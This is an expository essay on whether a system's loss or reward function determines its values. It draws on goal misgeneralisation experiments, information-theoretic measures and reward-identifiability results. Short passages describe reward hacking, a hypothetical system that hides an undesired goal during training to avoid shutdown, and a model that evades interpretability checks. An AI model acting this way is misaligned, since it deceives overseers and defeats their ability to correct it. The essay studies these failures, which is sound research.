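# Whether designed loss functions fix the values of trained systems

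## What it means for a system's values to come from its design

Developers of present-day AI systems mostly write a rule that scores behaviour, called a loss function or a reward, rather than writing out how the system should behave. They then run an automatic procedure, called training, that adjusts the system until its scores improve. Since people choose the scoring rule, it is natural to conclude that the finished system must pursue what its designers gave it to pursue, and that anyone can learn its goals by reading the rule. People draw this inference in arguments about whether advanced AI is dangerous, and in philosophical arguments about whether a machine could have purposes of its own.

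The investor Marc Andreessen gave a popular version of this view. AIwire's *‘AI Will Save the World’ Says Marc Andreessen* (2023) quotes him describing AI as "built by people, owned by people, used by people, controlled by people", and calling the idea that it might decide to kill humanity a category error. *the fantasies around basic ai drives* (2018), on the blog of Utrecht University's Responsible Intelligent Systems project, gives a more careful version, holding that optimisation algorithms have no use or meaning outside the search space in which people defined their goals. The deep-learning pioneer Yann LeCun makes a similar claim about future systems. According to Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*, he expects them to be "objective-driven", with guardrails built in, and therefore safe by construction. Nobody has built these systems yet, so he could be right about them even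 if the inference from design to values fails for systems trained as they are now.

Andreessen's list does not mention a loss function. People build a system's data set, network and hardware as well as its loss function, so knowing that people built the system is not enough to tell which part determined what it pursues, or whether anyone chose that part with this effect in mind.

### How training works

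A neural network is a large mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that such networks learn from examples, unlike ordinary software, which relies on hand-written instructions, and that when the model makes a mistake, the training algorithm changes the strength of the connections inside it.

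Take a language model, which learns to predict text. It receives the start of a sentence and assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, to every fragment of a word). The usual loss formula, cross-entropy, takes the probability *p* that the model gave to the word that really came next and returns −ln *p*. If the model gave the right word a probability of 0.5, the loss is about 0.69; at 0.9 it is about 0.11. The algorithm then computes the gradient, a list stating for every parameter how the loss would change if that parameter moved slightly, and takes a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

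θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ)

Here θ is all the parameters together, ∇L is the gradient and η is the step size. The optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into steps. Training repeats the step over a huge number of examples.

Reinforcement learning trains a system with a score instead of the right answer. The system has a policy, a function from situations to probabilities of actions. When it acts, it receives a score called the reward, and the algorithm changes the parameters so that actions that led to high reward become more probable. This process does not require the policy to represent the reward.

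A general-purpose model is trained under several scoring rules in succession. Bengio and colleagues describe a pretraining stage, in which the model takes in billions or trillions of items, followed by post-training. Post-training can include further learning from selected examples, reinforcement learning from human judgements of the outputs, and reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Anyone who holds that a model's values follow from its loss therefore needs to say which loss they mean.

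There is a further ambiguity in the word. The cross-entropy formula fits on one line and is the same whether the text consists of court judgements or recipes. The quantity that training actually lowers is the average of that formula over a particular body of data:

L_D(θ) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f_θ(x_i), y_i)

where ℓ is the formula, f_θ is the network, and the pairs (x_i, y_i) are the *n* training examples. The formula ℓ is the loss formula, and the average L_D is the empirical loss. Swap the court judgements for recipes and the empirical loss changes completely while the loss formula stays put. This matters because the inference under test gets much of its appeal from sliding between the two. A designer really did choose the loss formula, line by line, but the formula contains almost nothing about what to value. The empirical loss contains a great deal more, and no designer wrote most of it.

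### What counts as a value

A system's values, or evaluative structure, are whatever in it ranks options and guides its choices. An observer can describe them by what the system chooses or, where the methods allow, by what its internal representations do. Applying the word "values" to a machine may seem to beg the question, but a system can have values in this sense without feeling anything. Responsible Intelligent Systems doubts that algorithms literally have goals but grants that ascribing goals to them is a useful way of talking, which is enough to start from.

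An experiment on maze-running agents applies this definition. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained agents to reach a yellow line in a small maze, then put them in mazes that held two different objects, such as a red line and a yellow gem. They measured an agent's preference as the share of 1,000 test mazes in which it reached one object before the other. When agents sought a yellow line in mazes that also contained an invisible object, they stepped on the invisible object by accident about 20% of the time, so Ramanauskas and Şimşek treated a score of 80% as a full preference. They measured competence separately, by the number of steps an agent took to reach a goal, which was about 4 for a trained agent and about 96 for a random one. The separate measure is needed because an agent has a preference worth reporting only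 if it consistently goes straight to an object rather than wandering into it.

V, the values of a system, is better thought of as a whole pattern of rankings across situations than as one fixed list. *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024) compared how popular language models describe politically prominent people in the six official languages of the United Nations. The moral assessments differed between models from different regions, but they also differed when the same model, with the same parameters, answered in different languages.

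### Intention, objective and values

We need to distinguish what the designers hope for, what the loss or reward function scores, and what the trained system comes to value.

A scoring rule can reward something other than what its designer wants, a problem the AI safety literature calls misspecification. Suppose a manager wants a clean office and rewards a robot for each piece of litter it puts in the bin. The robot can earn more reward by tipping the bin out and starting again. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* describes the general pattern, reward hacking, in which an agent achieves its objective in ingenious ways that people did not intend. In an article for BBVA OpenMind, the computer scientist Stuart Russell quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener's 1960 warning that people had better be quite sure that "the purpose put into the machine" is the one they really desire.

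Wiener's phrase is a good warning about misspecification, but it treats the objective as the machine's purpose. A system can end up valuing something other than what training scored, even when the scoring rule is exactly what the designers wanted. The agent in the yellow-line maze was rewarded for reaching the line. If its designer wanted it to seek lines, the reward matched that aim on every training run. When the agent later runs past a red line to get to a yellow gem, it is not exploiting a loophole in the reward. Researchers call this kind of failure goal misgeneralisation. A system's values can be read off its loss only if the system comes to value what training scored, whether or not that is what the designers wanted.

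### Two claims that sound alike

Write the values of a trained system as the output of everything that went into producing it:

V = F(L, D, A, O, s)

L is the loss formula or reward rule. D is the training data or environments, together with the order in which training uses them. A is the architecture (the layout of the network), O is the optimiser, and *s* is the random seed, a number that fixes the chance elements of training, such as the initial weights. If this list is complete, V is trivially a function of all five together, so the interesting question is what L does by itself.

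Causal dependence is the claim that some change in L, with the other four held fixed, changes V. Structural derivation is the claim that V = g(L) for some rule *g*, so any two pipelines that share a loss formula produce systems with the same values. A reasonable defender will limit structural derivation to pipelines in which training succeeds, since a network too small to learn anything is weak evidence about losses.

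Causal dependence does not entail structural derivation. The area of a field, for example, depends on its length but does not follow from it alone. One case in which changing the loss changes a value is enough to establish dependence. Derivation requires the same loss to produce the same values across every data set, architecture, optimiser and seed, so one pair of systems with the same loss but different values refutes it. Derivation does not entail dependence either. If every loss produced the same values, *g* would be a constant, and V would follow trivially from L, as it would from anything else, without depending on it. People who trace a system's values to its loss presumably want the loss to make a difference and to be the only thing that does.

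The two claims also call for different experiments. Testing dependence requires changing the loss while holding everything else fixed, whereas testing derivation requires holding the loss fixed while changing everything else. Showing that rewarding honesty produces a more honest model than rewarding flattery does would therefore support dependence but not derivation.

The maze study by Ramanauskas and Şimşek tests whether a system's values can be derived from its design, and in its small setting they could not. They trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, using the same reward, network and procedure and changing only the random seed. Given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, most agents strongly preferred the gem, while several had no preference but navigated just as well. When a green line replaced the red one, many agents chose the line and others chose the gem. They propose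 that this happens because an agent sees the maze as three grids of numbers for red, green and blue light, and yellow is red plus green. An agent could learn to detect the yellow line through either the red grid or the green one and earn full reward. In simplified mazes with black backgrounds, an agent's choice between a red line and a green line accounted for a bit more than half of the variation in its choice between a yellow gem and a red line. In a larger batch of 512 agents trained on a white line, only one was both highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line.

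A defender of derivation could reply that the seed in this experiment also set which mazes an agent trained on, so part of the effect may come from D rather than *s*. That makes the cause less clear, but it doesn't support the claim that the loss formula fixes values. The mazes are also tiny and, as the study acknowledges, may have lacked the variety an agent needs to learn meaningful generalisations. A more interesting reply is that the agents share a goal, the yellow line, and differ only in how they detect it. This fails on the operational definition, because the agents rank the same options differently and act on the ranking. Still, it is unclear where perception stops and valuing starts in a system this simple, and the result would be stronger evidence in a system where the two were easier to separate.

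### How much the objective settles

The conclusion that V is not a function of L alone is rather weak. It would hold whether the loss settled nearly everything and the seed added a little noise, or the reverse. To distinguish these cases, we have to treat dependence as a matter of degree.

Philosophers of biology have worked on a similar problem. A gene makes a difference to a trait, but so do the cell around it and the conditions in which the organism grows, and biologists still tend to single out the gene. *Causal selection in context* (2025) describes accounts on which such choices can have a scientific basis, because causal relationships differ in general respects. Woodward (2009), in *Causation in Biology*, identifies three of these respects: stability, proportionality and specificity. Stability is how well the relationship survives changes in background conditions. Proportionality is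 how well the description of cause and effect avoids irrelevant detail. For example, whether a maze gives 10 points or 5 is probably irrelevant to which object an agent seeks, but which object earns the points is relevant. Specificity, in the sense that matters most here, is fine-grained influence. A radio's tuning dial is a specific cause of the sound, since different positions bring in different stations. The on-off switch matters just as much to whether there is any sound, but it is less specific because it can't be used to select a station.

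Griffiths, Pocheville, Calcott and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring Causal Specificity*, turned specificity into a number with the help of information theory. Their measure is the mutual information between a cause that somebody sets by intervention and its effect. Applied to losses and values:

I(L;V) = Σ p(l) p(v | l set) log₂ [ p(v | l set) / p(v) ]

The sum runs over all losses *l* and all values *v*. The result is how much setting the loss reduces an observer's uncertainty about the values, measured in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. The result can't exceed the uncertainty in either the loss or the values, so a choice between two losses can reduce uncertainty about the values by at most one bit.

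The stipulation that somebody sets the loss is meant to separate the loss's effect on values from the effects of confounders. Simoes (2024) points out that standard information measures can mislead readers who interpret them causally when confounders or selection bias are present. A comparison of the losses and values of existing commercial models would have this problem, because companies that differ in their training objectives also differ in their data and staff, and any of these differences could produce a correlation between objective and values.

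In a toy example of the measure, designers train an agent in rooms that each contain a red cross and a blue ring, and they toss a coin to choose which object gives a reward. A second toss determines whether the agent's network has an architecture that learns shapes more readily or one that learns colours more readily. This kind of tendency is called an inductive bias. If the cross is rewarded, "go to crosses" and "go to red things" earn the same reward during training, so the architecture determines which of them the agent learns.

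| Rewarded object | Shape-biased network | Colour-biased network |
|---|---|---|
| Red cross | seeks crosses | seeks red things |
| Blue ring | seeks rings | seeks blue things |

The four outcomes are equally likely, so the uncertainty about the agent's values is H(V) = log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Once an observer knows which object was rewarded, two outcomes and one bit of uncertainty remain, so I(L;V) = 2 − 1 = 1 bit. The architecture accounts for the other bit. Causal dependence is strong here, because changing the rewarded object changes the values whichever network the designers use, yet the objective removes only half the uncertainty about those values. Using the empirical loss instead of the loss formula would not change this result, because the rooms were the same throughout, and two agents with different architectures still end up with different values after training in the same rooms with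 the same reward.

The fraction depends on how common each objective and each network is. Griffiths and colleagues show that the specificity of a cause is not well defined without a probability distribution over its states. In the toy case, if designers reward the red cross nine times in ten, the objective contributes about 0.47 of 1.47 bits, or roughly a third. If every designer instead uses the same colour-biased network, H(V) drops to one bit and the objective determines all of it. Someone who had seen only colour-biased networks would find structural derivation obvious. In Woodward's terms, however, the link from "rewards the red cross" to "seeks red things" is specific but not stable, because it fails when the network is shape-biased.

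A low I(L;V) can also mislead. Suppose a reward rule gives either +1 or −1 for touching red, and the optimiser either maximises the reward or, through a sign error, minimises it. If separate coin tosses decide both, knowing the reward rule alone doesn't help an observer predict whether the agent seeks or avoids red, so I(L;V) is zero. Yet flipping the sign of the reward with the optimiser's setting unchanged always reverses the agent's behaviour, because the reward rule and the optimiser jointly determine it. For real systems, any estimate of how much of the values the objective explains therefore needs to come with the range of objectives and pipelines used for the average, and it would be rash to expect a single percentage for AI systems in general.

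### What designers choose besides the loss

So far the argument has treated the loss as the designers' only choice, which is unfair to anyone who thinks that values come from design in a broader sense. Designers also choose the architecture and the data. Bengio and colleagues describe developers collecting, cleaning and filtering data, partly to reduce harmful content and to improve representation across topics. Suppose a designer wants an agent that seeks red things, so she rewards the red cross and deliberately picks a colour-biased network. Her agent's values do not follow from the loss, but they do follow from the pipeline, and she intended them. Now suppose her colleague wants an agent that seeks crosses, and uses the same reward and network without knowing about the network's bias. He builds an identical agent, and the pipeline fixes its values just as firmly, even though he did not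 intend them.

"Not fixed by the loss", "not fixed by the pipeline" and "not intended" are therefore three different findings, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others. The maze agents show that a loss formula can leave values open, but the full pipeline may still fix them, since the same seed and settings should in principle produce the same agent again. Whether anyone could have foreseen the result is a separate question. The designers ran the procedure 512 times and got one agent that preferred white gems. They had chosen its seed only in the sense of entering a number, which doesn't show that they foresaw or intended the preference.

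*Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* concludes that a model's ideological stance appears to reflect the worldview of the people who made it. The loss formula is an unlikely source of the differences between models' stances, because developers in different countries use much the same cross-entropy formula for pretraining. The text that each company gathers and the answers it rewards in post-training are more plausible sources. If so, the makers do influence a model's values, but largely through parts of the pipeline other than the loss formula, and the study does not establish that they intended to.

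A system also doesn't always have a single designer. Bengio and colleagues note that different developers sometimes carry out different stages of building a system. In distillation, a developer trains a new model on the outputs of an existing one. The developer chooses the new model's loss function, but those outputs were shaped by an earlier training run, possibly at another company.

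## What a loss function settles and what it leaves open

During training, a loss function turns a model's outputs on the training inputs into a number. Two models that give the same outputs on those inputs have the same loss, however they compute their answers and whatever they would do on other inputs. In the notation used earlier, if f_θ₁(x_i) = f_θ₂(x_i) for every training input x_i, then L_D(θ₁) = L_D(θ₂). *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) starts from the possibility that two settings of a network's parameters can both do well on the training data and still behave differently afterwards. Which of them training produces depends on inductive bias and chance.

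A loss can determine much of what a model does on its training inputs. Suppose one sentence opening occurs many times in the training text, followed by "red" 70% of the time and "blue" 30% of the time. A model that gives "red" probability *p* and "blue" the rest has an average cross-entropy of −0.7 ln *p* − 0.3 ln(1 − *p*) on that opening. This is 0.61 at *p* = 0.7, its only minimum, and 0.76 at *p* = 0.9. Given enough data to make the frequencies reliable and a network large enough to represent them, a model with the lowest possible loss must give "red" a probability of 0.7. Rewards often determine less. If two routes to a goal are equally short, an agent gets the same reward for taking either, so the reward leaves the choice open even in training. An input that never occurs in training contributes nothing to the average loss.

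Even when a loss function settles how a model behaves, it can leave open how the model works internally. Two programs can sort lists by different methods and return the same result for every list, so a loss computed from their outputs would be the same on any set of inputs. Designers can partly get around this by scoring a model's internal activity as well as its outputs. Shah and colleagues suggest that interpretability techniques, used to study what a network computes, could help developers select models that produce good outputs for good reasons. They add that training might then produce a deceptive model that also evades these techniques.

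### A coin in a corridor

In a hypothetical task, an agent starts in cell 5 of a corridor of eleven cells, numbered 0 to 10, and can see where a coin is. Reaching the coin gives a reward of +1, and every other step gives −0.1. The episode (one run of the task) ends when the agent reaches the coin or after 20 steps. During training the coin is always in cell 10. An agent that goes to the coin gets −0.1 for each of its first four steps and +1 for the fifth, so its return, or total reward, is 0.6. An agent that always goes right makes the same moves and also gets 0.6.

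If the coin is in cell 0 instead, the agent that goes to the coin turns left and still gets a return of 0.6. The agent that goes right walks to cell 10 and pushes against the end wall until time runs out, which gives it a return of −2.0.

Suppose the designers keep the reward rule the same but move the coin to cell 0 in a fraction *p* of the training episodes. Going to the coin still has an expected return of 0.6, while going right has an expected return of 0.6(1 − *p*) − 2.0*p* = 0.6 − 2.6*p*. The gap is 2.6*p*. When *p* is 0 there is no gap, and more training with the coin in cell 10 would not create one. When *p* is 0.02 the gap is 0.052, about half the penalty for a single step, and when *p* is 0.5 it is 1.3.

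Moving the coin removes one ambiguity but leaves others. For example, an agent could look only at cell 10 and go right if the coin is there and left if it is not.

| Agent | Coin in cell 10 | Coin in cell 0 | Coin in cell 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the coin | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Goes right | 0.6 | −2.0 | 0.9 |
| Looks only at cell 10 | 0.6 | 0.6 | −2.0 |

As long as the coin is always in cell 0 or cell 10, the agent that looks only at cell 10 earns the same return as the agent that goes to the coin, whatever the value of *p*. The first agent fails when the coin is in cell 7, where the agent that always goes right happens to succeed. Two agents with equal return aren't necessarily equally likely to result from training, because a learning algorithm may find one of them much more easily.

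### The CoinRun experiments

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied a setup similar to the corridor but much larger. They used CoinRun, a two-dimensional video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 for reaching the coin. They trained agents on 100,000 computer-generated levels with the coin always against the wall at the right-hand end, then tested them with the coin in random places. The agents still got through the levels competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

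They then trained more agents with the same reward for the coin, but put the coin in a random place in some of the training levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels made the agents much better at pursuing the coin, and higher percentages helped more.

Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different learning algorithm and a network that had memory, averaging over ten random seeds. They changed how far the coin moved rather than how often. Agents that trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of a level later collected coins anywhere in the level. This result is encouraging because it suggests that a little variety in training may be enough for agents to learn to seek coins in places where training never put one.

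It is less clear whether the original agents ignored the coin completely. An agent running right will hit some coins by accident, so Langosco and colleagues estimated how often an agent would collect a coin it could not see. Their agents collected the visible coin more often than that, which might mean that the coin had some influence on them. Shah and colleagues, however, found that their original agent earned nearly the same reward whether or not the coin was visible. A follow-up paper, *CoinRun* (2023), suggests that its own standard agent's small advantage may come merely from having learned to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck.

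The same follow-up reports that an agent using a different algorithm did learn to pursue the coin. It trained with reward only in levels where the coin was at the right-hand end, then continued learning in the test levels without any information about reward. This is further evidence against inferring the goal from the reward, though it doesn't isolate the effect of the algorithm, because the agent also experienced levels with the coin elsewhere.

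Langosco and colleagues also examined what the original CoinRun system had learned internally. It had been trained with an actor, which chooses moves, and a critic, which estimates how much reward will follow. The critic's estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, where the coin had been in training, but the actor ran through the wall in all 114 cases in which it reached it. Training on one reward had given the actor and the critic different substitutes for the coin. If a system's values are whatever guides its choices, the actor is the better place to look for them, since it chooses the moves. On that definition, someone who looked only at the critic would have got the system's goal wrong, even though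 the critic is trained to predict reward.

Other experiments in the study suggest that a little variety in training is not always enough. In one, the agents were mice in a maze with cheese in the top right corner. The researchers gradually enlarged the region in which the cheese could appear, but the agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large. In another, agents earned a reward for opening chests, which required keys, but not for collecting the keys themselves. The researchers trained them where chests were twice as common as keys and tested them where keys were twice as common as chests. The agents went out of their way to collect every key before opening the last chests, although they could use only half of the keys.

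It is debatable whether the designers specified the right goal in CoinRun. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) treats the goal as correctly specified because the agent receives a reward if and only if it collects the coin. But choosing the levels is also part of setting a task, and in those levels "go right" was just as good an instruction. This objection seems fair as a point about who is to blame for the result, but it doesn't support the claim that a loss or reward formula fixes a system's values, because it makes the levels part of what fixes them.

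### What counts as misgeneralising a goal

An agent that runs past a coin might be pursuing something else, or it might be bad at collecting coins. Shah and colleagues offer a definition that separates these cases and applies to any learning system. They call a model *capable* of a task in some setting if it could be tuned to do the task well there with much less training than it would take to learn the task from scratch. They call its behaviour *consistent* with a goal if it does well at that goal without any tuning. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when, in a new setting, the model is capable of the intended task but its behaviour is consistent with some other goal instead. The model needn't represent any goal internally, and several goals may be consistent with the same behaviour.

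In one example, an agent earned rewards for visiting coloured spheres in the right order. During training, a partner that knew the order often led the way. When the researchers substituted a partner that always took a wrong order, the agent still navigated well around obstacles, but it followed the partner and did far worse than an agent moving at random, even though its inputs included the penalties it was receiving. When they instead flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which is a failure of capability.

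A model can learn an unintended pattern without reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked examples of evaluating arithmetic expressions. Every example contained exactly two unknown variables, so the model always had to ask for their values before answering. When given 6 + 2, Gopher tended to ask what 6 was, even though it had written instructions to give the value once all the variables were known.

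*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) shows why the distinction between goals and capabilities matters in practice, using the example of an agent that plans with a model of how the world works and a separate model of reward. Better knowledge of the world would usually make such an agent fail less in new situations. But if its model of reward is biased, better knowledge could make it plan more competently towards the wrong goal.

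These experiments show that the failure is possible, but they don't show how common it is. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they designed many of their examples to display it. The game-playing agents are also small and several years old, so their results are poor evidence of how often a current language model would fail this way.

### A lemma about ambiguous environments

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, state a general version of the problem. They model an agent as a mapping that gives a policy for every distribution of situations it might face. An agent is robustly capable on a set of distributions if its policy is optimal on each of them.

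Let U be the objective used in training and Ũ some other objective. A training environment is ambiguous between U and Ũ if both have the same optimal policies on every training distribution. Ũ substantially diverges from U if there is some distribution on which every optimal policy for Ũ performs very badly under U. The lemma also assumes that training may output *any* agent that is robustly capable on the training distributions. Training may then output an agent that optimises Ũ on new distributions if the environment is ambiguous between U and a substantially divergent Ũ.

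In the corridor, U is the reward for the coin. Let Ũ give +1 for first reaching cell 10, subtract 0.1 for every step that ends in another cell, and give 0 for staying in cell 10. When the coin is in cell 10, going straight there is optimal under both U and Ũ. When the coin is in cell 0, any policy that is optimal under Ũ still goes right to cell 10 and stays there, which scores −2.0 under U when 0.6 was possible.

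The conclusion follows because an agent in this framework can pair any distribution with any policy, so some agent optimises U on the training distributions and Ũ everywhere else. That agent is robustly capable in training, and the lemma assumes that training may output any agent with that property. The conclusion depends mostly on this strong assumption. Real architectures and optimisers have inductive biases that may make the misgeneralising agent very unlikely or nearly inevitable, and the lemma does not establish how likely it is.

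Success in training alone does not guarantee that a system will pursue the coin. A developer can still argue that it will, but the argument has to rest on something that does not follow from the reward rule, such as the bias of the learning algorithm or evidence about the network's internal workings.

Friedl and colleagues use the lemma to study whether developers can train a system to report honestly what it believes. Suppose developers train a model to judge whether code is correct, using an engineer's labels, and the labels are always right. A model that predicts whether the code is correct and a model that predicts what the engineer would say will score equally well on these labels, but they will give different answers on code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to notice. If the engineer already makes mistakes during training, and the model can learn to predict them, the objective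 does distinguish between the two. Under the paper's assumptions, every robustly capable model then predicts the engineer's verdict, which is not what the developers wanted.

Friedl and colleagues also draw on a theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt that an agent performing optimally under a wide enough range of changes must have learned the true causal structure of its environment. The theorem takes the agent's objective as given, so although it constrains what a capable agent has learned about the world, it doesn't establish what the agent would pursue.

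### Reasoning back from behaviour

If the training objective is an unreliable guide to a system's values, an observer could try to infer them from the system's behavior instead. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning have studied this problem for decades, usually to learn what people want, but their results are also relevant to trained systems.

In an example from Shah and colleagues, Alice strongly dislikes stopovers and also dislikes high prices and night flights. An assistant scores each flight by a weighted sum of its cost, its number of stopovers and whether any part of it is at night (1 if so, 0 if not), and looks for weights that predict her past choices. Alice's true weights are −1, −5 and −3. Her dislike of stopovers decides every choice the assistant has seen, so the weights 1, −5 and 2 predict those choices equally well. An assistant that adopts these weights will book expensive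 night flights.

More examples would correct this mistake, but some ambiguities survive unlimited data. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out exactly which reward functions share the same optimal policies in a given environment. Two reward functions R₁ and R₂ do so if there is a function Ψ, giving each state a value, such that

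E[R₂(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s)

for every state *s* and action *a*, with equality exactly when *a* is optimal under R₁. Here *s*′ is the state that follows, E is the average over what might follow, and γ is a discount on later rewards. The optimal actions have to achieve the full value Ψ(s), and all others have to fall short of it, but they can fall short by any amount. Optimal behaviour therefore reveals which actions are best without revealing how much worse the alternatives are.

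Some differences between objectives don't change what an optimal agent does. For example, suppose a rule gives an agent 5 points for entering a room and takes 5 points away when it leaves. If we ignore discounting and assume that the agent cannot end in the room, passing through it gains nothing, so the rule has the same optimal policies as it would without those points. Even if training worked perfectly, it would be a mistake to conclude from the rule that the agent will value being in the room.

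Such ambiguities are often harmless while the environment stays the same, since every candidate reward function makes the same behaviour optimal. They can become serious when the environment changes. Suppose an action leads to room A or room B with equal probability. One reward function gives 1 for reaching either room, and another gives 12 for A and −10 for B. The average is 1 in both cases, so an optimal agent behaves identically under both. If the environment changes so that the action leads to B nine times in ten, the averages become 1 and −7.8. Skalse and colleagues prove that, wherever the effects of actions change, a reward function that fitted the old environment can assign those actions any average reward in the new one. This result holds only when rewards can depend on where an action leads, and not just on the state and the action.

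A person's mistakes can help an observer infer their reward function. If the person compares pairs of short behaviours and errs more often when the two are close in value, the observer can infer the size of the difference from the error rate. Skalse and colleagues show that unlimited comparisons of this kind can determine the reward function completely, except for transitions that cannot happen, provided the observer knows the exact mathematical form of the errors.

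*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person by a reward function R and a planner *p*, which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. An observer sees only the resulting policy, π = *p*(R). For any policy and any reward function there is a planner that connects them, because a planner could produce that policy regardless of the reward. An agent that always walks right in a corridor might want to reach the right-hand end and plan well, want to reach the left-hand end and plan backwards, or have no preference and walk right out of habit.

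Preferring the simplest explanation of behaviour is not enough to identify the right one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner *p* and reward function R together. If (*p*, R) explains some behaviour, reversing both gives another explanation of about the same length, since the program needs only a couple of extra minus signs. Explanations that most people would consider absurd, such as the one in which behaviour doesn't depend on the reward at all, are among the shortest available. The argument assumes a reasonable programming language, because a contrived one could make any chosen explanation short. They also conjecture, with qualitative arguments, that a sensible account of human values and biases is much longer.

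Watching the agent in more environments does not necessarily help, because a strange enough planner can account for its behaviour in all of them. It can help if the agent is perfectly rational. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work by Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh showing that an observer who sees optimal behaviour under all possible dynamics can work out the agent's reward function, apart from harmless changes such as doubling every reward.

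How much this matters for a trained system depends on what one means by values. If they are just a pattern of choices, an agent that always goes right ranks right above left, and explaining its choices by two cancelling reversals adds nothing. The result matters when an observer wants to separate the system's goals from its mistakes, for instance to decide whether a CoinRun agent is seeking the coin badly or the right-hand end well. This requires some assumption about competence, which Ramanauskas and Şimşek's step counts in the maze and Shah and colleagues' test of capability both help to supply.

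Assuming that a system values whatever training rewarded, and counting every departure as an error, gives a single answer about its values only by presupposing the claim under test. Observers also have evidence beyond behaviour, including the system's internal activity, and researchers try to use this evidence when measuring preferences in language models. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) derives theoretical limits on how well anyone can predict an agent's actions in a new environment from its behaviour alone, assuming that a model of the world guides those actions.

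### Would broader training remove the ambiguity?

Much of the trouble described so far comes from situations that training left out, and the experiments support the natural reply that developers should include more of them. Moving the coin in 2% of levels had a large effect. Shah and colleagues found something similar in a small grid world where an agent collects apples for a reward and shields for protection against monsters. Agents trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were nearly always present, kept collecting shields after they had destroyed the monsters. Agents trained on 100-step episodes did not, and they behaved almost identically to agents trained on 200-step episodes, the length used in the test.

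The short episodes already distinguished the two goals, since apples earned a reward and shields never did. The agents still learned to over-collect shields, because doing so lost them little reward during training. Even when the data distinguish two goals in principle, the difference has to come up often enough, and affect reward enough, to change what training produces.

Training also has to vary in the right ways. The 100,000 CoinRun levels came from a set of games designed for variety, and the agents learned to handle new arrangements of obstacles. But the levels varied in almost everything except the coin's position. Developers can fix this easily if they realize that the position matters. Shah and colleagues point out that training always has many fixed features, such as the absence of a major world war or pandemic, and that people miss relevant variation even in image classification.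 One system for classifying skin lesions was more likely to call a lesion malignant if there was a ruler in the picture.

Developers can't feasibly cover every combination of circumstances, since 30 independent yes-or-no features already have more than a billion combinations, but they don't need to. The agents that trained with coins in the last fifth of the level generalised to the rest of it. In the maze with the cheese, though, agents needed much more variation before they stopped relying on location. How much variation is enough depends on how the learning algorithm generalises, so developers would have to know that in advance to be sure they had provided enough.

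Even where broader training works completely, it does not support structural derivation. The corridor's reward rule is the same at *p* = 0 and *p* = 0.5, yet it is compatible with a right-seeking agent at *p* = 0 and strongly favours a coin-seeking agent at *p* = 0.5. Success would show that the objective and a sufficiently rich set of situations settle behaviour together. Some defenders of design perhaps had this substantial claim in mind, but the loss formula is only a small part of it.

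Adding more training situations also cannot change the fact that they all occur in training. This matters if systems can tell, and Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real-world deployment. Shah and colleagues describe a hypothetical system that pursues an undesired goal but knows that its developers may shut it down if it behaves badly. It would behave exactly like a well-intentioned system throughout training, however varied the training was. That such a system is possible is not evidence that any particular model is one, but ruling it out requires either training that the system cannot tell from deployment or evidence other than its behaviour in training.

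Developers could instead let a system keep learning after deployment, so that nothing counts as outside training. Shah and colleagues tried a small version of this with an agent that earned a reward for chopping down trees. The trees grew back faster when more of them were standing, so the best long-run policy was to leave enough of them standing. At first the agent was so clumsy that getting better at chopping always increased its reward. Once it became skilled, it cut down nearly all the trees and then earned almost no reward for a long time before it learned to hold back. In versions where trees could not grow back once they were all gone, it had no chance to learn this.

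## How training updates turn rewards into preferences

As long as the coin in the corridor stays in cell 10, the reward can't explain why training produces an agent that always goes right rather than one that goes to the coin. Part of the explanation is how the learning algorithm changes the network after each attempt.

### One policy-gradient step

In REINFORCE, the simplest of the reinforcement learning algorithms known as policy-gradient methods, the agent plays an episode from start to finish and gets a return G. The algorithm then changes the parameters:

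θ ← θ + η G Σ_t ∇ log π_θ(a_t | s_t)

Here π_θ(a_t | s_t) is the probability that the policy gave to action a_t in situation s_t. Moving the parameters along the gradient of its logarithm makes that action more likely. The algorithm adds up these gradients over the episode and multiplies the total by the return G, so the actions become more likely if G is positive and less likely if it is negative.

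Suppose an agent at a junction goes right with probability *p* = 1/(1 + e^−z), where *z* is a number its network computes. *z* starts at 0, so *p* starts at 0.5. The agent goes right and ends the episode with a return of 0.6. The gradient of log *p* with respect to *z* is 1 − *p*, or 0.5, so with a step size of 1 the algorithm raises *z* by 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, and *p* rises to about 0.57. If the return had been −2.0, *z* would have fallen by 1 and *p* to about 0.27.

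The reward enters this calculation only through the number G. G determines the sign of the change and helps determine its size, but what the network was computing when it acted determines which parameters change and in what proportion. The update strengthens any computation that helped produce a rewarded action, even if it is unrelated to the goal. Researchers disagree about whether capable agents nevertheless come to want reward itself.

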